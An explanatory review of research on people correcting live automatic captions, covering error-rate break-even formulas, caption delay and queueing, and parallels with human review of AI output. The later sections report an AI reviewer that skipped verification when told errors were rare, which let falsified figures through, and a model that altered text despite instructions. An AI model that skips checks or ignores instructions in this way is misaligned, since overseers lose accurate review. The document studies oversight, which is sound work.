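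The groups also removed 23% of the punctuation errors and 15% of the capitalisation errors without being asked. Kuhn and colleagues take this as a sign that people tend to fix the errors that affect meaning, so the text may be easier to understand than expected from its WER. A simpler explanation for the capitalisation fixes is that German capitalises every noun, so an editor who replaces a wrong word with the right noun will usually fix the capital as well.

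### How much one editor fixes

A WER of 9.3% on 1,381 words means about 128 errors, or one every five seconds. The average group removed a net 43 of them. Dividing by three people and 10.2 minutes gives the work of one editor:

| Group | WER afterwards | Net errors removed | Share of errors removed | Per editor per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.2% | 43 | 33% | 1.4 |
| Best | 5.2% | 57 | 44% | 1.8 |
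| Worst | 7.4% | 26 | 20% | 0.9 |

Removing every error would have required each editor to fix about 4.2 a minute. The fastest untrained users of RealTimeEdit fixed 11 a minute, so typing speed was probably not the main obstacle. Editors seem more likely to have missed errors, noticed them too late, or left them for a colleague who also left them. The study does not separate these explanations.

WER counts only the errors that remain at the end, so these figures are net. A group that fixed 55 errors and spoiled 12 correct words would score the same as one that fixed 43 errors and spoiled none. The repair rate, the share of the machine's errors that correctors fix, would be 43% in the first group and 33% in the second. The first group's damage rate, the share of correct output that correctors make wrong, would be about 1%. Kuhn and colleagues report only the combined result.

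The Stuttgart experiment also did not include editors working alone, so nobody knows how much the second and third editors added. In the TED experiment, a single Mechanical Turk worker lowered the error rate by 2.6 percentage points. At 141 words a minute, that is about 3.7 errors removed per minute, nearly as many as the 4.2 that three Stuttgart editors removed together. The comparison is rough because the TED captions had twice the error rate, so there were more mistakes to find, and the language, speakers and software all differed. Still, an organisation with three people available would want to know whether to assign them all to one lecture or one to each of three lectures.

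The comparison also lacks a professional crew. Homma, Onoe and colleagues (2007), in *Experiment of Real-Time Captioning for Broadcast News Using Speech Recognition*, concluded that one or two error correctors and a re-speaker could caption typical news programmes live. Testing such a crew on the Stuttgart video would have shown how much of the remaining 6.2% was due to the editors' inexperience. A second attempt by the same editors might also have shown this, because Wu and Jain's hearing partners said that correcting became easier with practice.

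### Losing the thread

After the video, everyone filled in the Raw Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, scored from 0 to 100. Editors averaged 44.4 and the control group 13.4. Kuhn and colleagues describe the editors' score as "not overly demanding". Thirty-one editors called the task stressful or demanding, while 13 found it easy or even relaxing. Eleven said that correcting mistakes was rewarding. Many liked the teamwork, but five felt they were competing with their partners.

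The participants also took a quiz on the video's content. Editors answered 4 questions correctly on average and the control group 5.5, a statistically significant difference. In their comments, 33 editors said they had not been able to follow the content at all, 14 that they had followed it partly, and 9 that they had followed it. Several said they had listened and read to detect differences between the sound and the text, and had paid no attention to what the speaker was explaining. Others lost track mainly while fixing a word and just afterwards, much like the Mechanical Turk workers.

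The comparison with the control group probably overstates the effect of correcting, because the editors also had to read captions and the control group had none. A third group that watched the captioned video without editing would have shown how much reading and editing each contributed. The editors' comments suggest that editing mattered, but not how much it lowered their quiz scores.

The conditions were also unusually easy, with one professional speaker, a good recording and an audience of computer science students. A noisy seminar with several speakers would be harder for both the software and the editors. Unlike a finished transcript shown word by word, a live recogniser often changes words it has already displayed, so a word could change while an editor is fixing it.

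The WER of 6.2% describes the text after the editors had finished correcting it. Kuhn and colleagues also do not report how long wrong words stayed on the screen, so a deaf student reading along live may have seen many of the errors before anyone fixed them. In that case, the student's live captions had a WER above 6.2%, and the figure better describes the transcript the student takes home.

Korbinian Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition for Accessible Real-Time Captioning* (2025), brings this research together. According to its abstract, DHH readers' ratings indicate that correction can raise captions from medium to high acceptance. In the 2025 study, however, DHH participants rated only uncorrected automatic captions with different error rates, and the researchers compared those rates with the ones the editors had achieved. The abstract's conclusion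 is a reasonable inference if captions corrected to a 6% error rate read much like automatic captions with the same error rate. It could understate the benefit of correction if editors fix the most confusing errors first.

Kuhn's thesis also extends the WER calculation to detect wrongly split compounds and to track punctuation and capitals. German compounds are single words, so if software writes "Spracherkennung" (speech recognition) as "Sprach Erkennung", the standard calculation counts a substitution and an insertion, although no reader would be confused. The 2025 study's rules for standardising text do not mention compounds, so a few of the 128 errors may have been harmless ones like this, which editors would have had little reason to fix. Kuhn has released the calculation as open-source software, and the correction tool is part of an open-source video platform.

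### Correction as a separate job

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that dedicated editors should make the corrections, so that listeners can keep following the talk. This counts against Harrington and Vanderheiden's proposal that meeting participants fix the captions, at least when there are many errors. Participants could still fix the occasional name that only they know.

None of these researchers discuss reviewing AI output, but the same conflict seems likely there. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands one at a time while trying to build something is much like a student who corrects a lecture's captions before an exam. If the quiz result carries over, the programmer will know less about the program than someone who only watched the agent work. That matters because the programmer may have to repair the program later. Having a colleague do the checking would avoid this problem,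 and the colleague could help without being an expert, as long as an attentive person could see the errors.

However, the arrangement suits captions better than most AI output. The Stuttgart editors could check the captions against the speaker's voice, and they reduced the errors by a third even though most of them could not follow the content. Some AI review is similar, such as checking that the figures in a summary match those in the original document. But a reviewer has to know what a program is for to judge whether a change to it is a good idea. A dedicated reviewer who handles hundreds of separate changes may never learn this. The loss of understanding that lowered the Stuttgart editors' quiz scores by a few points would then make the review itself worse.

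For work of the second kind, it may help to separate finding errors from fixing them. RealTimeEdit let two people split the job this way, and Wu and Jain's partners could flag a word and move on. The Stuttgart editors had trouble following the video during and just after a correction, so a reviewer who only flagged doubtful output for someone else to fix should keep up more easily. Neither captioning study measured this, but it would be easy to test by using the same video and quiz with a group of editors who can flag errors but not correct them.

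## How the machine's error rate changes what correction is worth

The Stuttgart editors removed a third of the errors from captions in which about one word in eleven was wrong. They might have saved time by deleting much worse captions and typing their own, and they might have added more mistakes than they removed if the captions had been nearly perfect. Correction is worthwhile only when the error rate is between those two limits, and the lower limit matters more as the software improves.

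### When typing from scratch is faster

In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency*, Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) looked for the point at which an automatic transcript stops saving time. They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. The larger one, which Gaur (2015) had first presented under the same title, used 16 one-minute clips from TED talks and 160 workers in ten groups. One group typed the clips from scratch. Each of the other nine edited automatic transcripts with a different word error rate (WER), from 15% to 55%. To produce realistic mistakes, they limited the number of possibilities the speech recogniser considered as it decoded the sound. They accepted a finished transcript only if its WER was below 10%, so that workers couldn't save time by leaving most of the errors in.

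Editing was faster than typing when the word error rate (WER) was below about 30%, and slower above that. The time workers needed peaked at a WER of around 45% and then fell, because they started giving up on the worst transcripts. Above 50%, 42.5% of workers deleted large parts of the text and began again, compared with 7.1% below 30%. Between 30% and 45%, most workers seem to have kept editing text they should have thrown away. In the second experiment, 16 workers each saw transcripts of varying quality, and seeing good ones made them less willing to abandon bad ones.

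The editors had to read, listen and type together, as live correctors do, and a wrong word that sounds like the right one is easy to accept. These workers were not captioning live, so the limit for a live corrector may be different. Still, the automatic transcripts in the Tokyo meetings had error rates of 29% to 43%, which may be part of the reason why the corrected captions took so long to appear. (Japanese is slow to type, so editing may pay at higher error rates there than in English.)

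*Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) also compared editing with typing, but measured quality as well as time. Its nine participants, who ranged from skilled transcribers to crowd workers in the Philippines, transcribed the parts of four TED talks that the recogniser had been least sure about. On average, editing took about half as long as typing from scratch and was more accurate. Editing lowered the WER of the automatic text from 17.6% to 13.1%, while people who typed without seeing that text ended up at 21.2%. That last figure was high mainly because the crowd workers did worse than the software when they worked without it.

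However, editors missed more errors when there were more to find. Once the WER passed roughly 20% to 30%, participants produced a better transcript by retyping every word in an empty box, with the automatic text in view, than by editing it. The two studies roughly agree on the error rate at which editing stops being the best method, though Sperber and colleagues would keep the bad transcript in view rather than discard it.

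Programmers who use AI may have gone through a similar crossover. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They also misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, much as the Mechanical Turk workers failed to notice when a transcript slowed them down.

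*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data. The 19% slowdown compares typical tasks. In total hours, the slowdown was 24%, or 34% without an adjustment for the longer tasks that happened to fall in the AI group. The data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. In METR's follow-up from late 2025, the nine returning developers were 18% or 25% faster with AI, again depending on the measure. Because the group was so small, and METR warned that the developers who took part might not be typical, the size of the speed-up is very uncertain. A change from slowdown to speed-up would be expected if the tools had become accurate enough to be worth correcting. However, METR's trial did not set or vary the AI's error rate, so the parallel with captions is an inference, and both rounds used tools well behind those of late 2026.

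### When correction adds more errors than it removes

Kuhn and colleagues expect that as speech recognition improves, respeaking will become less useful and people will be able to concentrate on corrections. They can only keep doing so while the machine makes enough errors to correct.

Suppose a share E of the words is wrong at the start. The correctors fix a share r of the wrong words (the repair rate) and spoil a share d of the right ones (the damage rate). The error rate afterwards is:

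E′ = E(1 − r) + (1 − E)d

The first term is the errors they left in, and the second is the errors they made. Correction helps if E′ is smaller than E, which requires Er to be larger than (1 − E)d. Solving for E gives the break-even point:

E > d / (r + d)

For Stuttgart, E is 9.3% and E′ is 6.2%, but d is unknown. Assume that the editors spoiled one correct word in 200, so that d is 0.5%. Then:

0.062 = 0.093(1 − r) + 0.907 × 0.005

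This gives a repair rate of about 38% and a break-even error rate of 0.005 / (0.382 + 0.005), or about 1.3%. Here is what the same editors would do to 1,000 words of better and worse captions:

| Errors before | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76 | 4 | 128 |
| 93 | 36 | 5 | 62 |
| 50 | 19 | 5 | 36 |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| 13 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The number of added errors hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the words are correct in every row and any of them can be spoiled. The result depends heavily on the assumed damage rate. If d were 0.1%, the break-even error rate would be 0.3%. If d were 1%, it would be 2.3%. (The formula also ignores surplus words, which a corrector can delete or add. A full calculation of WER needs a separate term for them.)

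People do make wrong edits. In *Evaluation of interactive user corrections for lecture transcription* (Kolkhorst, Kilgour and colleagues, 2012), 11 people, most of them students, corrected transcripts of recorded German lectures. They could work at their own pace, and their only instruction was to fix whatever bothered them. The word error rate fell from 32.7% to 22.1%, but only 77% of the edits were right. Clicking on a word brought up a list of the recogniser's alternatives. About two-thirds of the edits came from these lists, and fewer than half of those were right. Kolkhorst and colleagues suggest that people accept a poor correction if they can select it quickly, which is a reason for caution about AI tools that offer reviewers ready-made fixes.

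A wrong edit does damage only when it changes a correct word. Replacing a wrong word with the misspelling "aligment", for example, leaves the number of errors unchanged. The participants edited about a fifth of the words, and their wrong edits affected between 4% and 5% of the text. If every wrong edit had changed a correct word, the damage rate would have been about 7%, but it was probably much lower. Training also seems to matter, since 97% of the edits were right in another researcher's earlier test, where most of the correctors worked on speech technology.

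The formula can also describe a person who reviews an AI system's output, though none of these studies uses it that way. Fixing an error then becomes catching a bad output, and damage becomes rejecting or spoiling a good one. The two mistakes seldom cost the same. If missing a bad output costs c times as much as rejecting a good one, the break-even point becomes:

E > d / (cr + d)

With the Stuttgart rates and a c of 100, the break-even error rate drops from 1.3% to 0.013%. A reviewer who sometimes refuses harmless commands can therefore be worth having even if only one command in several thousand is dangerous, provided the reviewer catches 38% of the dangerous ones.

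### Language models as correctors

A language model can also correct transcripts, and costs much less than a person. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured repair and damage separately for such correctors. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, transcribed short recordings and then corrected its own drafts, either from the text alone or with the audio as well. The last two columns show how often it put a mistake into a transcript that had none:

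| Speech | WER of the draft | WER after text-only correction | Correct transcripts broken, text only | Correct transcripts broken, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 2.4% | 5.2% | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 10.0% | 9.7% | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 17.7% | 16.8% | 12.8% | 2.3% |

Text-only correction more than doubled the errors in the best drafts. It slightly improved the other two sets, though those improvements could be due to chance. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, but the three sets also differ in other ways that could matter, such as language and the use of a synthetic voice.

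Without the audio, the model tended to replace a correct phrase with one that seemed more likely. In one medical recording, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it left the phrase alone. The audio led the model to make fewer changes overall, so it also fixed fewer real errors in its own drafts. But when the transcript came from a separate speech recogniser, the model introduced fewer errors and fixed more with the audio than without it. It could then correct "see you soon" to "seizure", the word the speaker had said. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the audio adds little when the model has already transcribed it, but provides new evidence when the model is correcting another system's transcript.

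These results may not hold for other models. Voxtral, a second model in the study, rarely changed anything and showed no such pattern. The instructions also differed between the versions with and without audio, which accounts for some of the difference in repairs. Still, a person who reviews an AI's answer without seeing the documents it is based on is in much the same position as the text-only corrector.

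Another way to limit damage is to restrict what the corrector may change. *CARTGPT* lets its language model fill in only the places where a professional captioner has marked a missing word or hit the wrong keys. The model sometimes simplified other phrases despite instructions not to, so the software restores the captioner's words everywhere else. If a corrector cannot change correct text, d is zero and correction can never make the transcript worse, however few errors it contains. But then no one fixes errors in the text the corrector isn't allowed to change. *CARTGPT* leaves alone any mistyped word that forms another real word, such as "lab board of directors" for "labrador".

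### Speech recognition now

In tests between March and August 2026, Kudryavtsev and colleagues used separate speech recognisers that had word error rates of 4.0% on synthetic Russian speech, 7.3% on Russian audiobooks and 16.1% on English medical dictation. Some of the medical errors may be spelling differences, because the scoring counts "post operative" as an error where the reference has "postoperative". The Stuttgart transcript's error rate falls within the same range.

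Noise raises the machine's error rate considerably. When Kudryavtsev and colleagues added echo and loud background sound to some of the synthetic recordings, the WER of Gemini's audio-assisted transcripts rose from 2.2% to 6.0%. *CARTGPT* added noise from places such as exhibition halls to lectures, medical interviews and telephone calls. OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had an average WER of 28.3% on these recordings, against 16.6% for professional captioners and 11.0% for the combination of the two with a language model. Whisper's results varied so much that its WER must have been above 30% on many of the recordings. That test dates from 2024, and newer recognisers might do better.

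Correcting captions should still be worthwhile in most situations, because none of these figures is below the 1.3% break-even point. At a 4% error rate, though, correcting at the Stuttgart rates would remove only about one error per 100 words. In a noisy room, a corrector could instead be close to the upper limit.

Some AI output is already much more accurate than any of these captions. For an experiment on checking, Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write 140 short financial briefs, each with nine figures from companies' quarterly reports. Every figure was correct, so a person reviewing the briefs would have spent time without finding a wrong figure to fix, and might have introduced errors.

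### People miss more when errors are rare

So far r has been a fixed number, but people find a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on AI systems that pass some of their cases to people, cites experiments on the effect by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Wolfe's group described it in 2005 in searches for rare items in images, and in 2013 found that newly trained airport screeners miss rare targets too.

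People who label data for AI systems show the same effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of images in a batch that contained what the labellers were looking for. As targets became more common, the labellers missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one of the studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets even when targets made up 10% of the images, a proportion close to the error rate of the Stuttgart captions.

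Adding more labellers made those misses worse. Suppose each person independently misses 55% of targets. A majority vote of three then misses 57%, and a vote of seven misses 61%, because voting amplifies the more common answer. Merging several reviewers' verdicts therefore works only if each reviewer is right more often than not on the cases that matter, which may not be true when errors are rare.

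The rise in false alarms complicates the break-even formula, since damage is a kind of false alarm. When errors become rare, people apparently become more willing to accept everything, so r and d may both fall. The break-even point depends only on their ratio, so it stays at 1.3% if both halve. But at an error rate of 2%, the editors would then remove only 1.4 errors per 1,000 words instead of 2.7. If r falls to 20% and d stays at 0.5%, the break-even point rises to 2.4%. Neither the captioning studies nor the labelling study measured both rates on text that people were correcting.

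The German lectures show a hint of the effect. Participants lowered the WER by 40% in the lecture with the most recognition errors (initial WER 38.7%), but by only 16% in the one with the fewest (22.9%). Damage explains some of this difference, because it cancels more of the benefit when there are fewer errors to fix. But it could explain all of the difference only if the damage rate were about 14%, twice the highest plausible value. Kolkhorst and colleagues think people stop bothering with small corrections once a transcript is good enough to read. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine lectures and they also differed in subject and speaker.

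### Trusting a system that is usually right

A long run of correct output can make a reviewer less attentive. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that even experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right, and recovered when its reliability varied. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, which is consistent with this finding, though tiredness could also explain it.

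Automation bias can also appear without a long run of correct output. *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You*, by Levit, Huang and colleagues, found it in transcription. Seeing the recogniser's text influences what transcribers write, so the resulting transcript is a poor standard for judging whether the recogniser has improved. Their alternative was to have one crowd produce several versions and a different crowd choose the best.

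*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and which a combined system would therefore send to people to catch the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people its top two answers made them considerably more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

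Reviewers of AI agents also tend to be confident when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a hidden way. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to help reviewers by listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

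These experiments show that people miss many errors in AI output, but they did not vary the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show that people miss more as AI improves.

The error rate may be hard to establish. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study from five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written medical notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict. The paper also cites a study in which changing an automated judge's criterion lowered the measured rate on the same 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

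### When it is reasonable not to check

People may also check less because checking takes time. Lijo calculates when checking is worthwhile for someone who wants to lose as little time as possible overall. Suppose that it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with one that slips through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the drafts contain an error. Above that level, the ideal checker keeps looking until the chance that an error remains has dropped to 0.85%.

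As a result, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error whether the machine gets 20% of them wrong or 2%. A better machine saves the checker time but doesn't improve the final work until checking stops altogether. The checker's repair rate is 96% when 20% of drafts are wrong, 58% when 2% are wrong, and zero at 0.85%. It falls even though this imaginary checker never gets bored or trusts the machine too much.

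Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It received financial briefs, some with one figure that Lijo had falsified, and could look up the true figures one at a time. According to its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which would save time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew that 2% did, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. It almost never checked only some of the figures, although a single well-chosen lookup would often have been worthwhile.

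The reviewer did badly when it was given the wrong error rate. In one set of 40 drafts, Lijo told it that only 3% contained an error, when 30% did. It made no lookups in 29 of the reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

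Lijo warns that this is not direct evidence about people. The model was following costs written into its instructions, while human reviewers rarely have such numbers and may not use them when they do. Still, consultants in an earlier experiment that Lijo discusses were also faster and more often wrong when they used AI on a task it handled badly. With GPT-4 and some training in using it, they took 26 minutes and got 60% right, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% without AI.

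### Planting errors on purpose

When real errors are rare, organisations can plant known errors, called seeded faults, in the output before a reviewer sees it. Ghanem recommends seeded faults because they keep reviewers in practice and because the share that a reviewer catches shows whether the review is working. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were a measure of this kind.

Suppose a reviewer catches 19 of 50 planted errors and also reports 12 genuine ones. The repair rate is about 38%, so there were probably about 32 genuine errors (12 / 0.38), of which 20 got through. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 planted errors. The true repair rate could easily be between 26% and 52%, in which case between 11 and 34 genuine errors got through. To estimate the damage rate as well, the organisation needs some items it knows to be correct, so it can count how many the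 reviewer rejects or spoils.

All this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which they may not be. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the false figures copied from another company in the same brief, where the duplicate made them easier to spot, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the machine's own errors with how often the same reviewer misses planted ones. If a reviewer misses 80% of the machine's errors and 62% of the planted ones, the ratio is about 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that the reviewer shares some of the machine's blind spots and that results on planted errors overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. Calculating the ratio requires a set of the machine's own errors that someone has identified by other means.

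One remedy is to plant errors so that they are less rare. If 0.5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and the organisation plants enough errors to bring the total to 5%, the reviewer encounters errors ten times as often. The labelling study suggests that this should reduce misses but increase false alarms. That is probably a good trade for dangerous commands, but it may not be for minor errors, because nearly all the output is correct and even a small rise in the damage rate affects a lot of it.

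This method is poorly suited to live captions because a deaf reader would see the planted errors before anyone removed them. A captioning service could instead use planted errors in training sessions with recorded lectures. They are easier to use in reviewing AI output when the system can hold an output back until the reviewer has decided and then remove the planted ones. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and contains no experiment, so it does not establish how many planted errors a reviewer needs or how soon people would learn to recognise them.

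## What a fixed delay allows a corrector to do

A reviewer can remove an error before anyone sees it only if the output is delayed, and live captions cannot be delayed for long. Kushalnagar and colleagues set the limit at five seconds after the speech, so that readers can follow a conversation and join in. At 170 words a minute, a reader who is five seconds behind has not yet seen the last 14 words. When a lecturer asks the class a question, someone who can hear it often answers within a second or two, before that reader has seen the question.

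Readers also have to connect the captions with what they see. If a lecturer points at a slide and says "this peak here", a late caption arrives when the lecturer is pointing at something else. Many readers combine captions with lip-reading or with what they can still hear, which is why the DHH focus groups of Kuhn and colleagues wanted as little delay as possible. At least half of the participants rated the importance of latency at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the average was 5.4, so some of the others cared much less.

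### What delay costs the reader

The five-second limit is a convention, and readers seem to mind much shorter delays. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, showed clips of live American television to 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. The clips had either the broadcaster's own captions or automatic ones, and either kind could be in time with the sound or late. Viewers rated the quality of the captions and how much they had understood, both from 1 to 7:

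| Captions | Delay | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |
| Broadcaster's | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcaster's | 8.5 seconds on average | 3.66 | 4.74 |

Each second of delay lowered quality by a little under 0.2 points in both cases, with no sign that delays under five seconds were harmless. Hard-of-hearing viewers were the harshest, rating the broadcaster's captions two points lower when they were late. Deaf viewers, who were less likely to have the sound on, minded less. One participant thought a delay of up to one second was reasonable. Another found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, unless a large chunk was missing.

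Viewers could replay the clips as often as they liked, which nobody can do in a lecture, so delay may reduce understanding more in a classroom than it did here. But these were short television clips, and someone reading along with a long lecture might get used to a steady delay.

If each second of delay continues to lower readers' ratings by about the same amount, holding captions back for six seconds to correct them would lower their rating by about a point. The corrections would have to raise the rating by more than that to make up for the delay.

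### Where the seconds go

A corrector can't start until the software has produced some text. *Evaluation of Real-Time Transcriptions Using End-to-End ASR Models* (Arriaga, Pozo and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of cutting continuous speech into pieces for the Whisper recogniser. Cutting every two or three seconds gave the shortest delay but the worst transcripts, because a cut can fall in the middle of a word and short pieces provide little context. Waiting for a pause gave the best transcripts but the longest delay. A compromise that overlapped each piece with the one before was 1.5 to 2 seconds faster than waiting for a pause, but raised the WER by 2–4%.

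If those are percentage points, the Stuttgart editors removed about as many. A captioning service that sped up its recogniser to give its correctors two more seconds could lose all the accuracy the correctors added.

The corrector then has to notice the error, find its place in the text and type the right word. Typing is quick, as the people who typed for Scribe managed 77 words a minute, or 0.8 seconds a word. The fastest untrained users of RealTimeEdit made 11 corrections a minute, or 5.5 seconds each. Even without a cursor, the workers in the experiment by Gaur, Metze and Miao (2015) took 6.7 seconds per word. Most of that time seems to go on listening, comparing and finding one's place again.

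A rough budget for correcting one word, using the faster of those two rates, looks like this:

| Step | Seconds | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2.0 | The delay Thompson and colleagues chose as typical of live automatic captions |
| Noticing and locating | 4.7 | What remains of RealTimeEdit's 5.5 seconds after typing |
| Typing | 0.8 | 77 words a minute |
| Display | Close to 0 | Assumed |
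| Total | 7.5 | |

This is 2.5 seconds over the limit. The trained touch typists that Wald and Bain imagined would make 15 corrections a minute, or one every four seconds, which is still a second too slow. Professional stenographers can meet the limit because they type directly from the speech, whereas a corrector has to wait for the software's version and then compare the two.

When Takagi and colleagues captioned meetings in Tokyo, the captions took far longer than the five-second limit, mostly because of human correction. The other steps took between two and nine seconds, so in some of the meetings the software alone may have used up all of that time.

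### When errors arrive faster than anyone can fix them

The budget covers a single error, but at 135 words a minute and a WER of 9.3%, the Stuttgart captions contained a new error every 4.8 seconds on average.

Suppose that one corrector notices every error, deals with them in order and needs six seconds for each. The first error is fixed six seconds after it appears. The second appears at 4.8 seconds, but the corrector is busy until 6 and finishes it at 12, when it has been on the screen for 7.2 seconds. Every further error waits 1.2 seconds longer than the one before it:

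time on screen of error n = 6 + 1.2 × (n − 1) seconds

An error that appears after one minute stays on the screen for 20 seconds, and one that appears after ten minutes stays for more than two and a half minutes.

Delaying the captions doesn't solve this, because a fixed delay gives the corrector extra time only once, and a corrector who fixes errors more slowly than they appear uses it up. If readers see the text 10 seconds late, the corrector fixes the first four errors in time and misses the deadline for the rest. With a 20-second delay, the corrector fixes the first 12 in time, which covers about a minute of speech.

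The corrector would do better to skip some errors. If the corrector skips every fifth one and goes straight to the newest, no correction takes longer than 9.6 seconds, however long the lecture lasts. The corrector has time to fix only four errors out of five either way, but a reader with a ten-second delay now benefits from every correction. Skipping an error may feel like bad work to a conscientious person, so a captioning service would probably have to tell its correctors to do it.

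The alternative is to add people. Errors that take six seconds to fix and arrive every 4.8 seconds make enough work for 6 / 4.8 = 1.25 correctors, so two can keep up on average. But real errors come in clusters, and some take longer to fix than others. If errors arrive at random moments and the time to fix them varies randomly around six seconds, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before someone starts on an error:

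average wait = C × 6 / (k − 1.25)

Here k is the number of correctors and C is the probability that all of them are busy when an error appears. (The formula for C is longer. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked it out for telephone exchanges.)

| Correctors | All busy | Average wait | Average time until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly always | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 48% | 3.8 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
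| 3 | 16% | 0.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 4 | 4% | 0.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

A third corrector nearly eliminates the queue, and a fourth adds very little. No number of correctors brings the average below six seconds, because extra people can fix more errors but can't fix each one faster. Recognition adds another two seconds, so even a large team would miss the five-second target on most errors.

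By this calculation, the three Stuttgart editors had time to correct almost every error and should have been idle more than half the time. They removed only a net third of the errors, which is another sign that typing speed did not limit them.

### Delayed sound in the Stuttgart experiment

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether delay helps. In some groups, three editors heard the sound 0, 10 and 20 seconds late, so that they worked on different parts of the text and the later ones could catch what the earlier ones had missed. These groups did no better than those without a delay, and the differences among the four arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Since the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also wanted minimal latency, Kuhn and colleagues concluded that spreading editors out in time is neither effective nor viable.

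The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the arrangement with the lowest error rate, 5.8%, the third editor also proofread with the sound delayed by 10 seconds. The low rate could easily be luck, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from having one proofreader work with delayed sound.

The delayed editors also had no more time for each error. They heard the speech at normal speed, so errors still came every 4.8 seconds. To test whether the editors needed more time, an experiment would have to slow the audio, as Scribe's TimeWarp did for typists, or let the editors pause it.

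### What a live reader would have seen

The final WER of 6.2% doesn't depend on how quickly the editors worked. Neither the article's appendices nor the abstract of Kuhn's thesis, *Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition for Accessible Real-Time Captioning*, gives correction times. Kuhn and colleagues did not show DHH readers the edited text because they didn't want the quirks of individual editing groups to affect the ratings. They propose a test with live recognition, live editing and live readers as future work.

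The missing correction times matter a good deal. If F is the share of the improvement that the editors made before the reader reached the words, the reader's WER is:

reader's WER = 9.3% − 3.1% × F

If half of the improvement came in time, the reader saw captions with a WER of about 7.8%. If only a fifth did, the WER was 8.7%, hardly better than that of the uncorrected captions. Late corrections seem likely in the arrangement where editors took turns. Each editor received pieces of 100 to 200 characters, very roughly 6 to 13 seconds of speech at this speaking rate, and could keep working on a piece while two colleagues had their turns. A correction made within the rules could therefore come 20 seconds late. Etherpad, the shared editor used in the experiment, keeps a history of changes, so it may still be possible to calculate F.

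How useful a late correction is also depends on how long the captions stay on screen. According to Kushalnagar and colleagues, television captions show one or two lines for two to four seconds, while classroom captions show 15 to 20 lines for up to a minute. A correction that comes after 12 seconds is therefore useless on television, but in a classroom it can still help a student who was puzzled by "twenty four lexus" and looks back.

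### Text that changes after it appears

Captions that appear immediately and change later avoid the delay, but they are harder to read. The recognition software makes most of these changes itself as it processes more speech. According to Google Research's *Modeling and improving text stability in live captions*, the resulting flicker is distracting and tiring, and makes conversations difficult to follow. The paper proposes software that matches new text to the old, considers meaning when merging them, and animates the changes smoothly.

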